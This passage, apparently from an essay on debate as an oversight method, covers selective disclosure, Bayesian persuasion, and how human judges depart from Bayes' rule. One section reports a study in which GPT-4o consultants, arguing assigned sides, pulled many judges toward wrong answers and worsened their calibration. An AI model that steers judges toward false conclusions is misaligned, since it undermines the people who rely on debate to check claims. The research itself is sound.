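The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.52/0.88, or about 0.59, so silence should lower the verdict from 0.5 to 0.52/1.40 = 0.371. A naive judge, who ignores selection, stays at 0.5. The debater shows a result in 30% of cases, so the selection-aware judge's average verdict is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.371 = 0.5, which equals the prior. The naive judge's average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, although only half of the claims are true. Experiments are needed to test whether people lower their verdicts after silence by about the right amount.

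The debater with an unfavourable result has good reason to hide it, since showing it would bring the verdict down to 0.2. How much protection silence offers depends on how likely the debater is to hold a result:

| Probability that the debater holds a result | Verdict after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.447 |
| 0.6 | 0.371 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 |
| 1 | 0.200 |

The last row shows complete unravelling. A judge who assumed it here, when the true probability is 0.6, would give a verdict of 0.2 after every silence and average 0.38 over all cases. In this example, treating every silence as a confession is a worse mistake than ignoring silence, because 0.38 is further from 0.5 than the naive judge's 0.59.

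When results come in more than two grades, unravelling stops before the worst results are shown. In the laboratory example, a debater who holds a result with probability 0.6 shows 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and hides 0.3 and 0.1, because silence leaves the verdict at about 0.39. If the probability is 0.9, silence leaves the verdict at only 0.24, so the debater also shows 0.3 and hides only 0.1. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) states the general result, which it credits to Dye and to Jung and Kwon (1988). An informed manager discloses values above a single threshold, which is below the average value and falls as the manager becomes more likely to be informed.

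Other obstacles can also stop the unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines several of them in one model by giving the sender a disclosure cost that the receiver doesn't know. The sender discloses more when this cost is lower or when the matter itself is more uncertain. Full disclosure is still possible with a positive cost, especially if extreme outcomes are fairly common. In Dye's model, the sender discloses more, not less, when the receiver reads disclosures imprecisely (*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, 2026). This is probably because such a reader has trouble telling a mediocre result from a good one, so a debater risks less by showing a mediocre result.

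### A ceiling on persuasion

The averages in the silence example follow from a general rule. If the judge knows the debater's selection rule and has an accurate prior, the average verdict over all cases equals the prior, however cleverly the debater selects. (The same rule can serve as a test of machine judges.) It also limits how often a debater can succeed. Suppose the verdict reaches some level *t* in a share *s* of cases. Those cases alone contribute at least *s* × *t* to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. So *s* × *t* is at most the prior, and

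share of cases in which the verdict reaches *t* ≤ prior / *t*

With a prior of 1/2, no debater can raise a rational judge's credence to 0.8 in more than 62.5% of cases. The debater in the silence example did so in 30%.

A naive judge has no such protection. When the two coins are equally likely, a reporter who names three heads whenever possible can do so in 85% of cases, and each time the naive judge's probability rises to 8/9. A reporter can bring a rational judge to 8/9 in at most 56% of cases.

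A designer may care more about false claims in particular. Among the cases in which a rational judge reaches *t*, the claim is true in at least a share *t*. The false claims accepted can therefore be at most (1 − *t*)/*t* times as many as the true ones accepted, and there cannot be more of those than there are true claims:

share of false claims that reach *t* ≤ (prior / (1 − prior)) × ((1 − *t*) / *t*)

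With a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 0.9, this is one false claim in nine. Raising the threshold to 0.99 makes it one in 99, but the judge will also accept fewer true claims.

Both limits hold on average over many cases. In a single case, a rational judge can reach a high verdict on a false claim, just as a sound test sometimes gives the wrong result. The limits fail if the judge is wrong about the prior or about how the debater selects evidence.

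### Committing to an inquiry in advance

The best-known illustration of the ceiling comes from the 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow that founded the study of "Bayesian persuasion". A prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if it reaches 0.5. Before knowing whether the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor chooses an investigation, which may be any procedure with known error rates, and must report the result.

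A perfectly accurate investigation would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge, who knows these rates, gives each incriminated defendant a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5 and convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, the maximum possible (0.3/0.5). Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the judge has reasoned correctly.

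The prosecutor's power here comes from designing the inquiry, and the judge believes the result because the prosecutor is bound by it. Suppose instead that the prosecutor can choose which findings to show after seeing them. The prosecutor runs ten independent tests, each of which incriminates 80% of guilty and 20% of innocent defendants, and shows the judge one incriminating result if there is one. A naive judge raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.63 and convicts. Since 89% of innocent defendants get at least one incriminating result, this judge convicts in 92% of all cases, far above the ceiling. A judge who knew the result was selected from ten tests would raise the probability only to 0.32 and acquit.

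Against a rational judge, a sender who chooses which evidence to show after seeing it cannot do better than one who commits in advance to a rule for what to show. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) uses the payoff from commitment as an upper bound on what a sender can get by withholding evidence. Milgrom's unravelling result needs a graded response, such as the size of a buyer's order, so that a sender with better evidence gains by standing out. A yes-or-no decision removes that incentive, so the sender need not fall well short of the bound.

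Suppose there are ten equally likely situations, and the defendant is guilty in three of them. The prosecutor knows which situation is the real one and can prove any true statement about it. In the three guilty situations and three of the innocent ones, the prosecutor proves only that the real situation is "one of these six". The judge then puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts, so 60% of cases again end in conviction. In the guilty situations the prosecutor could prove more, but has no reason to, since the judge already convicts. In the other four situations the prosecutor can't prove this statement, because it is false. If the judge responds to any other statement by assuming innocence unless the statement rules it out, neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The game has another equilibrium, in which the judge also assumes innocence after "one of these six" and convicts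 only the guilty.

In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) give general conditions under which a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well as one who committed in advance. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses an experiment before knowing the truth and then decides which outcomes to disclose. The experiment may differ greatly from the committed prosecutor's, but the judge allows for the selective disclosure and ends up with the same beliefs as under commitment.

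The judge can make commitments too, such as announcing in advance which evidence will be enough. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) compares commitment by the judge, commitment by the sender and no commitment, in a model where each situation allows only certain pieces of evidence. Without commitment, the best equilibrium for the judge is as good as the best rule the judge could have announced, and the worst is at least half as good. Announcing a rule therefore helps the judge mainly by ruling out the bad equilibria. Commitment can increase the sender's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Computing the best commitment is NP-hard for either side, even approximately, but finding an equilibrium without commitment takes only polynomial time.

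### Two opposed parties

A judge who lacks the knowledge that unravelling requires might rely on an opponent instead. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between the parties brings out all the relevant information. Competition may be unnecessary for a strategically sophisticated judge who knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, but it is generally not enough for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. The exception that matters for courts and debates is that even an unsophisticated judge can reach the full-evidence verdict when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

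As in a feature debate with enough turns, if the verdict strayed from what the full evidence warrants, one of the parties would gain by revealing everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition as having, in each possible state of the world, a sender who wants that state known. That party must also hold the evidence and have time to present it. It lacks the evidence if only the other side's investigators found the document, and it lacks the time if, like Kovařík and Carey's debaters, it has one turn too few.

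The coin example shows how a time limit can reduce a judge's accuracy. Suppose one reporter can name up to three heads and an opponent can name up to three tails. In 70% of cases, both reach their limit. A naive judge then sees three heads and three tails and puts the probability at 1/2. A selection-aware judge learns only that there were between three and seven heads, which is equally likely with either coin, and also arrives at 1/2. If they guess at random when the probability is 1/2, either judge picks the right coin 65% of the time overall. A judge who saw all ten flips would be right 86% of the time, and so would a selection-aware judge who heard a single reporter with no limit on the number of heads. In this example, a selection-aware judge gains more from lifting the limit than from hearing a second reporter.

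Hyun Song Shin compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a 1998 article on arbitration. He argued that two opposed parties can serve an arbitrator better than the arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator would on average be as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a prior of 1/2, that its supporter can prove it with probability 0.8 when it is true, and that the opponent can disprove it with probability 0.4 when it is false. If neither produces proof, the claim is probably false, because the supporter could usually have proved it if it were true. The probability that it is true falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. An arbitrator who accepts any proof offered, and rules against the claim when there is none, is right 90% of the time overall. An arbitrator who investigates alone, finds the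 answer with probability 0.6 (the average for the two parties) and otherwise guesses is right 80% of the time.

The arbitrator has to know which party is more likely to hold proof. Putting the burden of proof on the wrong party lowers accuracy to 70%, which is worse than the solo investigation. If both parties are equally likely to hold proof, at 0.6 each, the arbitrator learns nothing from silence, and the two procedures are equally accurate in this simple version.

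Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, went further and defended a jury that neglects selection and starts out prejudiced. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes their model. The truth is the probability *p* that a coin comes up heads, which both litigants know and the jury does not. Each litigant pays for every flip. The plaintiff shows heads and the defendant shows tails. The jury treats what it sees as a random sample and adds it to its prior beliefs, which work like imaginary flips seen before the trial. In the numerical examples, the jury still estimates *p* correctly.

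A short calculation shows why. Let *H* and *T* be the heads and tails in the jury's count, including the imaginary ones, so that its estimate is *H*/(*H* + *T*). One more head raises the estimate by about *T*/(*H* + *T*)² and costs the plaintiff 1/*p* flips on average. One more tail lowers it by about *H*/(*H* + *T*)² and costs the defendant 1/(1 − *p*) flips. Each side stops when the next item is no longer worth its cost. If both have the same amount at stake and pay the same price per flip, this happens when

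*H* / *T* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

and the jury's estimate is then exactly *p*. The side with the truth in its favour finds supporting evidence more cheaply and so produces more of it. Prejudice drops out because the side it favours buys less evidence.

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and each flip costs a hundredth of the amount at stake. A jury that starts with one imaginary head and four imaginary tails has an initial estimate of 0.2 and a final estimate of 0.7. A jury that starts with two imaginary heads and eight imaginary tails has the same initial estimate but is harder to move, so the defendant does best by producing no evidence, and the jury's estimate stops at 0.66. Froeb and Kobayashi therefore require both litigants to produce evidence.

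The result also depends on other assumptions. If the plaintiff pays half as much per flip as the defendant, the jury's odds are twice as high as they should be, and its estimate is 0.82 instead of 0.7. The same happens if the jury counts every head twice, because the litigants then have no reason to correct the error. Botelho reports that when Farmer and Pecorino (2000) gave the jury a multiplicative bias instead of imaginary flips, they similarly found that competition did not remove the bias and sometimes made it worse. In a debate with a fixed number of free turns, the mechanism disappears because both sides use all their turns.

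Froeb and Kobayashi concluded that critics may have overstated the case against juries. Their model supports this conclusion when the judge is prejudiced about the answer, but not when the judge consistently gives too much weight to one kind of evidence.

### When the judge does not know the selection rule

All the calculations for a selection-aware judge need a selection rule, and often nobody can supply one. De Cooman and Zaffalon's *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* gives the example of a medical test that is always right, for a disease that 1% of patients have. One patient's result is missing. If results go missing at random, this patient is healthy with probability 0.99. But if the laboratory loses only positive results, the patient is certainly ill, and if it loses only negative ones, the patient is certainly healthy. Someone who knows nothing about how results go missing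 can only say that the probability that the patient is healthy lies between 0 and 1.

Their general method, the conservative updating rule, considers every way in which the missing findings could have turned out, called a completion:

lowest verdict = the smallest P(claim | findings shown, completion)

highest verdict = the largest P(claim | findings shown, completion)

The judge reports both numbers, accepts the claim if both are above the threshold, and rejects it if both are below. Otherwise the judge suspends judgment or asks for more evidence.

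The conservative interval runs from the lowest to the highest verdict in the enumeration described earlier, which keeps the findings already shown fixed and fills in the others in every possible way. One of these completions is the true one, so the interval always contains the full-evidence verdict, whatever the debater's motives. Suppose a debater in the burglary example shows only that the alarm rang. The naive verdict is 0.583. The conservative interval is 0.032 to 0.905, and the full-evidence verdict, which includes the earthquake, is at its lower end.

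The rule makes one assumption about selection, which is that a judge who knew every finding would reach the same conclusion whichever ones the debater had tried to hide. This is reasonable when the list of findings is complete. It fails if the debater also knows something not on the list, such as a private confession, and lets it influence the selection.

The guarantee makes the judge's conclusions vaguer. De Cooman and Zaffalon apply their rule to a standard teaching network about lung disease, for a patient who smokes and has an abnormal X-ray. Treating the other findings as missing at random gives a probability of cancer of 0.646. The conservative interval runs from 0.1 to 0.934 in their paper, although the odds they give for the upper end, 686 to 45, work out at 0.938. The lower end assumes that the patient has tuberculosis, which would explain the X-ray without cancer. The interval for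 the heads-heavy coin, given the three reported heads, is almost uninformative, running from 0.059 to 0.999.

Even the Monty Hall puzzle has no definite answer under the rule. Suppose the host must open an empty door, but the contestant does not know how he chooses when both of the other doors are empty. The probability that the prize is behind the other closed door can then be anything from 1/2 to 1. Switching is then never worse than staying, but De Cooman and Zaffalon do not count it as strictly better. If the host may also decline to open a door, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

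The judge can compare two possible answers using only the part of the network that contains the variable in question, its parents, its children and its children's other parents. If this part is a polytree, the comparison takes time proportional to its size. Checking a claim against every possible completion can therefore be much easier than finding a debater's best selection.

One objection is that no judge is this ignorant. In the silence example, the conservative interval after silence is 0.2 to 0.8. A judge who knows that the debater shows only results that favour their own side, but not how likely the debater is to have one, can narrow the interval to between 0.2 and 0.5, which is half as wide.

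Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, accept a version of this objection. They call the earlier rule the most pessimistic approach, and the assumption that findings go missing at random the most optimistic. Under their replacement, the judge averages in the usual way over findings that are missing for reasons unrelated to their content, and considers every way the rest of the missing findings could have turned out.

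Suppose a debater in the burglary example shows only Mary's call. If the judge knows nothing about why John's call and the earthquake are missing, the interval is 0.024 to 0.841. If the judge learns that John was away that week, John's silence is no longer suspicious and only the earthquake remains in doubt. The interval then shrinks to 0.031 to 0.384, and a judge with a threshold of 1/2 can reject the claim. In a debate, the judge would similarly separate findings that neither side could have obtained from findings that a debater might be holding back.

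Someone still has to decide which findings belong in which group, and they cannot do so from the shown findings alone. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that one can never tell from incomplete observations alone whether the gaps are random, because checking would require the missing values. A court or laboratory could learn its debaters' habits from past cases in which the full evidence later came out. Without such cases, a precise verdict on selected evidence depends on an assumption about the debater that the judge cannot test.

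## Checking whether human judges fit the Bayesian benchmark

A person's verdict can differ from the computed one because the person mishandled the evidence, or because the computation used a prior, a network or a list of findings that doesn't fit the case. Experimenters can mostly avoid the second problem by building the case out of chips or cards, so that anyone can check the right answer. Real disputes don't allow such a check, and some apparent mistakes turn out to be sensible conclusions from different assumptions.

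### How far a single finding moves people

The psychologist Ward Edwards described the classic result in 1968. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red, leaving four reds. The odds are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 0.97. Most people estimate between 0.7 and 0.8, which is 25% to 41% of the correct shift in log-odds. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

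A judge who gives every finding half its proper weight is therefore at the mild end of Edwards's estimate. In the six-finding example, halving the weights gives the three findings for the claim log-odds of +1.5, +0.5 and +0.5, and the three against it −1 each. A debater can then move the total log-odds as high as +2.5 or as low as −3, so the range of reachable verdicts shrinks from 0.015–0.970 to 0.111–0.850. The verdict on the full evidence moves from 0.333 to 0.414. If the debater can show only one finding, the range shrinks from 0.20–0.889 to 0.333–0.739.

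But this judge is no harder to mislead when the decision threshold is 1/2. The prior is also 1/2, so halving the weights never changes which side of the threshold the verdict falls on. The judge still accepts the claim on the same 22 of the 64 subsets, including F1 with G1, which now gives a probability of 0.586. Conservatism helps only when the threshold is well above the prior. With a threshold of 0.9, an ideal judge who sees only F1 and F2 accepts the claim at 0.941, while the conservative judge never accepts it. The same caution would also make this judge reject many well-supported true claims.

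People do not underweight everything, however. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that the direction of the error depends on the strength of the finding. They showed 500 online participants one card at a time, drawn from one of two decks, and asked for the probability of each deck. By changing the numbers of spades and diamonds, they varied the card's likelihood ratio from 1.02 to about 20. Earlier experiments of this kind had almost all used ratios of at least 1.5, which may be why psychologists saw so much conservatism. With very weak cards, participants answered as though the evidence were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues fitted the average response with

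perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. The two are equal at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Applying this rule to each of the six findings and adding up gives the last row here:

| Judge | Lowest | F1 and G1 only | All six | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.015 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.970 |
| Halves every weight | 0.111 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.850 |
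| Follows the fitted rule | 0.033 | 0.600 | 0.374 | 0.946 |

The range is again narrower than the ideal judge's, because all six findings have likelihood ratios of 2 or more. With weak findings it becomes wider. If a debater presents twenty independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, an ideal judge moves from an even prior to 0.87, but a judge following the fitted rule moves to 0.95. The range computed for an ideal judge is therefore not a safe outer limit when the findings are weak.

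A debater could also gain by breaking up strong evidence. F1 has a ratio of 8, which the fitted rule reduces to 4.6. If the debater could split it into six separate findings with a ratio of √2 each, their combined effect would be 10.6. Both calculations assume that people apply the rule to each finding in turn and add the results, which an experiment with single cards does not test.

The pattern also appeared outside the card experiment. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans, as a game progressed, how likely a team was to win. The fans reacted too much to early baskets, which are weak evidence of the result, and too little to late ones. Prices in sports betting and in options on the American stock market showed a similar pattern. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so the comparison used a property of all Bayesian beliefs. On average, the sum of the squared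 changes in a belief must equal the fall in its uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). Beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off, and by the right amount or too little near the end.

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people overreact when a situation is complex, because they attend to only part of it. A trial with dozens of findings is far more complex than a draw from a bag, so jurors may not share the conservatism of Edwards's participants.

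### Worthless findings, weak support and order

An irrelevant finding should not change a judge's verdict, but in 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley showed that irrelevant information often does change people's judgments. They gave people a telling fact about someone, such as one that made child abuse more likely, and gave some of them irrelevant personal details as well. People who saw the details made less extreme judgments, which the three psychologists called the dilution effect. In 1989, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that the effect was stronger when people expected to have to justify their judgments, as judges in debate experiments often do.

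Weak support for a claim can even make people less confident in it. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported in 2011 that people given one weak reason to expect a policy to succeed thought success less likely than people given no reason did, although others rated the same reason as supportive. Craig McKenzie and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in two-sided disputes, where a weak case for one side could increase confidence in the other.

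A judge who averages instead of adding would make both mistakes. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) describes such a judge, who averages the verdicts that each finding would justify alone. F1 alone gives 0.889 and F2 alone gives 0.667. Adding F2 to F1 therefore lowers the averaging judge's verdict from 0.889 to 0.778, whereas it would raise an ideal judge's verdict to 0.941. An irrelevant finding alone would leave the verdict at 0.5, so adding one to F1 lowers the average to 0.694, and adding three lowers it to 0.597.

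The averaging judge's reachable range in the six-finding example is 0.20 to 0.889, and a debater can reach either end with a single finding. This range is narrower than the ideal judge's, but a debater has more ways to move the verdict within it. A debater with no evidence against F1 can undo half of its effect on an averaging judge by presenting an irrelevant detail about the weather, which would only waste a turn before an ideal judge. Any list of permitted findings therefore has to include the irrelevant ones, and a debater with good evidence has a reason to leave some of it out.

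Debaters can also choose the order in which they present the findings. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) gave mock jurors the same evidence in a murder case, but varied whether each side's evidence was arranged as a story or witness by witness. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 that explains some order effects. A supporting finding closes part of the gap between the current belief and certainty, and an opposing finding removes part of the current belief. Suppose each finding has a strength of one half and the judge starts at 0.5. Support followed by opposition moves the verdict to 0.75 and then 0.375, while opposition followed by support moves it to 0.25 and then 0.625. The side that speaks last wins, even though the two findings are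 equally strong. People who revise their opinion after each item often favour the latest one, but those who wait until the end may give more weight to what they heard first. Calculating the range of verdicts for such judges requires going through sequences of findings instead of subsets. Six findings have 64 subsets but 1,957 sequences, counting the empty one.

### Evidence left out and evidence counted twice

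The earlier calculations of the reachable range assume a judge with selection neglect, so it matters how closely people match that assumption. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky tested this in 1996 with short legal disputes. All participants read the background facts, then read either one lawyer's argument or both, and predicted how a jury would decide. Those who read one side knew that another existed and could easily have guessed what it would say, but their predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than those who read both. Asking them to think about the strength of the missing side reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

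These participants may have been unsure how much the missing argument was worth. Benjamin Enke removed that uncertainty in an experiment published in 2020, in which participants estimated an average from random numbers and knew the rule that decided which numbers they would see. In a simplified version with invented details, a computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and shows the participant only those above 100. The participant sees 110, 130 and 150, which average 130. The three hidden numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 100. A substantial share of Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they saw. His further tests suggested that many of them never thought of the hidden numbers, and that this happened more often when the calculation was more complex.

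Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested unravelling directly. A sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver tried to guess it, and the sender earned more from higher guesses. If everyone reasoned as in Milgrom's model, silence would mean a 1. Senders revealed high numbers but often hid low ones, and receivers guessed too high after silence. Repeated feedback on the true number made receivers more sceptical, but jurors who serve once don't get such feedback.

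People therefore fall between the naive judge and the selection-aware one, and individuals differ. In the earlier example of a debater who may or may not have a test result, the naive judge's verdicts average 0.59 and the selection-aware judge's average 0.5. If half the judges are naive and half are selection-aware, the average is about 0.545, so the debater keeps half the gain from hiding bad results.

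Repetition causes a related error. In another experiment, Enke and Florian Zimmermann showed some participants four independent estimates of an unknown number. They showed others one of these estimates and its average with each of the other three, from which the original four could be recovered with simple arithmetic. Suppose the estimates are 12, 4, 4 and 4, so the right answer is 6. The second group sees 12, 8, 8 and 8. Averaging these gives 9, because the 12 contributes to all of them. Many participants made this mistake, though some fully corrected for the overlap. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) cites further studies in which people missed the redundancy between witnesses who relied on the same evidence, but did better at allowing for witnesses' similar backgrounds.

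This error can widen the reachable range considerably. In the burglary example, it raises the verdict on the two neighbours' calls from 0.557 to 0.87. A debater with ten witnesses who all repeat the same rumour would gain even more.

### Jurors and debate judges

Studies of mock jurors must choose whose prior to use. David Faigman and A. J. Baglioni (1988) used the jurors' own. They asked jurors for a probability of guilt before and after telling them that the defendant's blood type matched the culprit's, then compared the second answer with what Bayes' rule gave from the first. The jurors changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required.

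William Thompson and Edward Schumann had described two more specific mistakes a year earlier. Suppose a juror starts with a 0.1 probability of guilt and learns that the defendant has the culprit's blood type, which 1% of people share. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the probability should rise to 0.92. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy takes the 1% as the probability of innocence and puts guilt at 0.99. One who commits the defence attorney's fallacy reasons that thousands of other people match too, so the match is worthless, and stays at 0.1. The wording of the evidence affected how often people made the first mistake. An advocate might move this juror almost anywhere between 0.1 and 0.99 while presenting the same blood-type evidence.

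None of these experiments involved a live debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) held debates before judges who disagreed strongly about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges were asked whether claims from a set of 121 were true. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

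| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges benefited most, ending 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance with about 220 sessions of each kind (the text gives *p* = 0.2, although a figure caption gives *p* < 0.01). The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

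Rahman and colleagues sorted the judges by their general views on the pandemic, but the two groups were almost equally accurate about the specific claims before hearing any argument. A vaccine sceptic, for example, may have no firm opinion on which masks block aerosols. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether debate can change the mind of a judge who is confidently wrong about the claim itself at the start.

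The sessions show how far a single consultant can move judges. Judges began on the consultant's side in 225 of the 448 sessions and ended there in about 327 (73%), although the consultant was right in fewer than half of all sessions. Judges who ended on the consultant's side were right 56% of the time, compared with 71% for those who ended on the other side. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half of them gave it up.

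The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse, and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better. A judge who followed Bayes' rule with an accurate prior and knew how the consultant chose evidence would score 0.25 or lower on average.

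Developers also train AI systems on human judgments, including mistaken ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore lists systematic human error as an open problem. It calls for experiments on whether small changes to what people see in a debate can drastically change the outcome. The order and dilution effects suggest that they can.

### Whose prior and whose network

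The most famous experiment used to show that people misuse findings may not show a mistake. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Many psychologists have treated this as plainly irrational, on the grounds that the same evidence cannot favour both sides.

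Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that it can. In their medical example, a patient has one of four diseases, and the dispute is over which of two classes the disease belongs to. L1 and L2 are in one class and Y1 and Y2 are in the other. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Two doctors agree on all this but start with different probabilities:

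| | L1 | L2 | Y1 | Y2 | Class L in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Dr. B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

One test result is L1 and another is Y1, and they cannot both be right. Dr. A thinks Y1 is much more common than L1, so Dr. A concludes that the L1 result is probably wrong and lowers the probability of class L from 0.35 to 0.18. Dr. B thinks L1 is much more common, concludes that the Y1 result is probably wrong, and raises the probability of class L from 0.65 to 0.82. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same two results, but their estimates are now further apart.

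The difference between the two doctors is even clearer when a debater selects which tests to show. By showing Dr. A none, one or both of the tests, a debater can produce a probability of class L between 0.10 and 0.50. For Dr. B, the range is 0.50 to 0.90. The ranges overlap only at 0.50, so someone who checks a debate using Dr. A's prior learns almost nothing about how far a debater could move Dr. B. If the findings were independent, a different prior would only shift the range, but here the doctors' priors for the individual diseases also determine how strongly each test counts as evidence about class L.

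This defence has limits. In the earlier *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern and colleagues proved that two Bayesians can't move in opposite directions on a yes-or-no claim if they agree on how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false. The six findings meet this condition, so if one judge becomes more confident after seeing F1 and another becomes less confident, at least one of them has made a mistake or rejects the likelihood ratio. Two Bayesian judges can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about a further variable that affects the evidence. When Jern and colleagues generated random networks with one such variable, the two simulated people moved in opposite directions in 10% to 23% of trials for most kinds of network. In half of those cases they moved apart, and in the rest they moved closer together.

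Jern and colleagues tested their explanation on 417 people, because a possible rational explanation may not be the true one. They supplied the medical case and the disease frequencies, which left less room for private assumptions. In one condition, the two conflicting tests should have made people more certain of their first diagnosis, and in another, less certain. People became more certain more often in the first condition than in the second, but many got it wrong. Among participants who should have become more certain, 43% did so if the experimenters had first asked them which test was more likely to be accurate. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain (40%). Jern and colleagues call this qualified support for their account.

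The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a different difficulty for the defence in a 2023 essay also called *Rational Polarization*. A rational judge's verdicts average out to the prior, and so do the opinions a standard Bayesian expects to hold later. If Dr. A could predict that the next tests would favour class Y, Dr. A should already have moved towards Y. Yet people often can predict which way their opinions will go, for instance when they choose whom to listen to. On the standard assumptions, that is irrational whatever network they have in mind. Dorst concludes that the standard assumptions are wrong and that predictable polarization can be rational.

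An examiner can detect one kind of error without agreeing on which Bayesian network the judge should use. If a judge's belief in a claim would rise after every possible debate about it, no prior or network can justify that under standard Bayesian assumptions. Jern and colleagues give the similar example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green.

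Pilditch and colleagues raise a different objection to the benchmark, arguing that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot properly represent what people tell one another. Suppose the prior probability of a storm tomorrow is 50%, and two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say there will be one. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and each friend repeats a report correctly 80% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian network can correctly calculate that one friend's statement raises the probability to 68%, and that both statements together raise it to 82% if the friends read separate reports but only to 76% if they read the same one.

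Now suppose the listener hears only from a third friend, Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie. In Pilditch and colleagues' network, Danny predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends did, 50% if one did and 30% if neither did. After Danny predicts a storm, the listener's probability of a storm is about 57% whether or not Alex and Jessie read the same report. The two answers match because each friend who predicts a storm makes Danny 20 percentage points more likely to predict one, so only the average number of such predictions matters. Pilditch and colleagues say they match because Danny's table of probabilities is the same in both cases. But if Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the table would still be the same in both cases, and the answers would be 82% and 76% again.

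This correction doesn't answer their deeper objection. Danny's table describes what Danny does, but the network cannot work out what Danny *ought* to say after allowing for the shared report. A modeller who wants each person in a chain to reason well has to work that out separately and enter it by hand. Conversations also go in both directions, which the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot show.

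A judge deciding how much to trust Danny can reply that Danny's actual habits are what matter, and that a record of past predictions would reveal them. Such a record can be used for a forensic laboratory or an AI system with a long history, but rarely for a witness who testifies once. The computed ranges are therefore more trustworthy for physical traces and documents than for hearsay.

### Persuading a judge who departs from Bayes' rule

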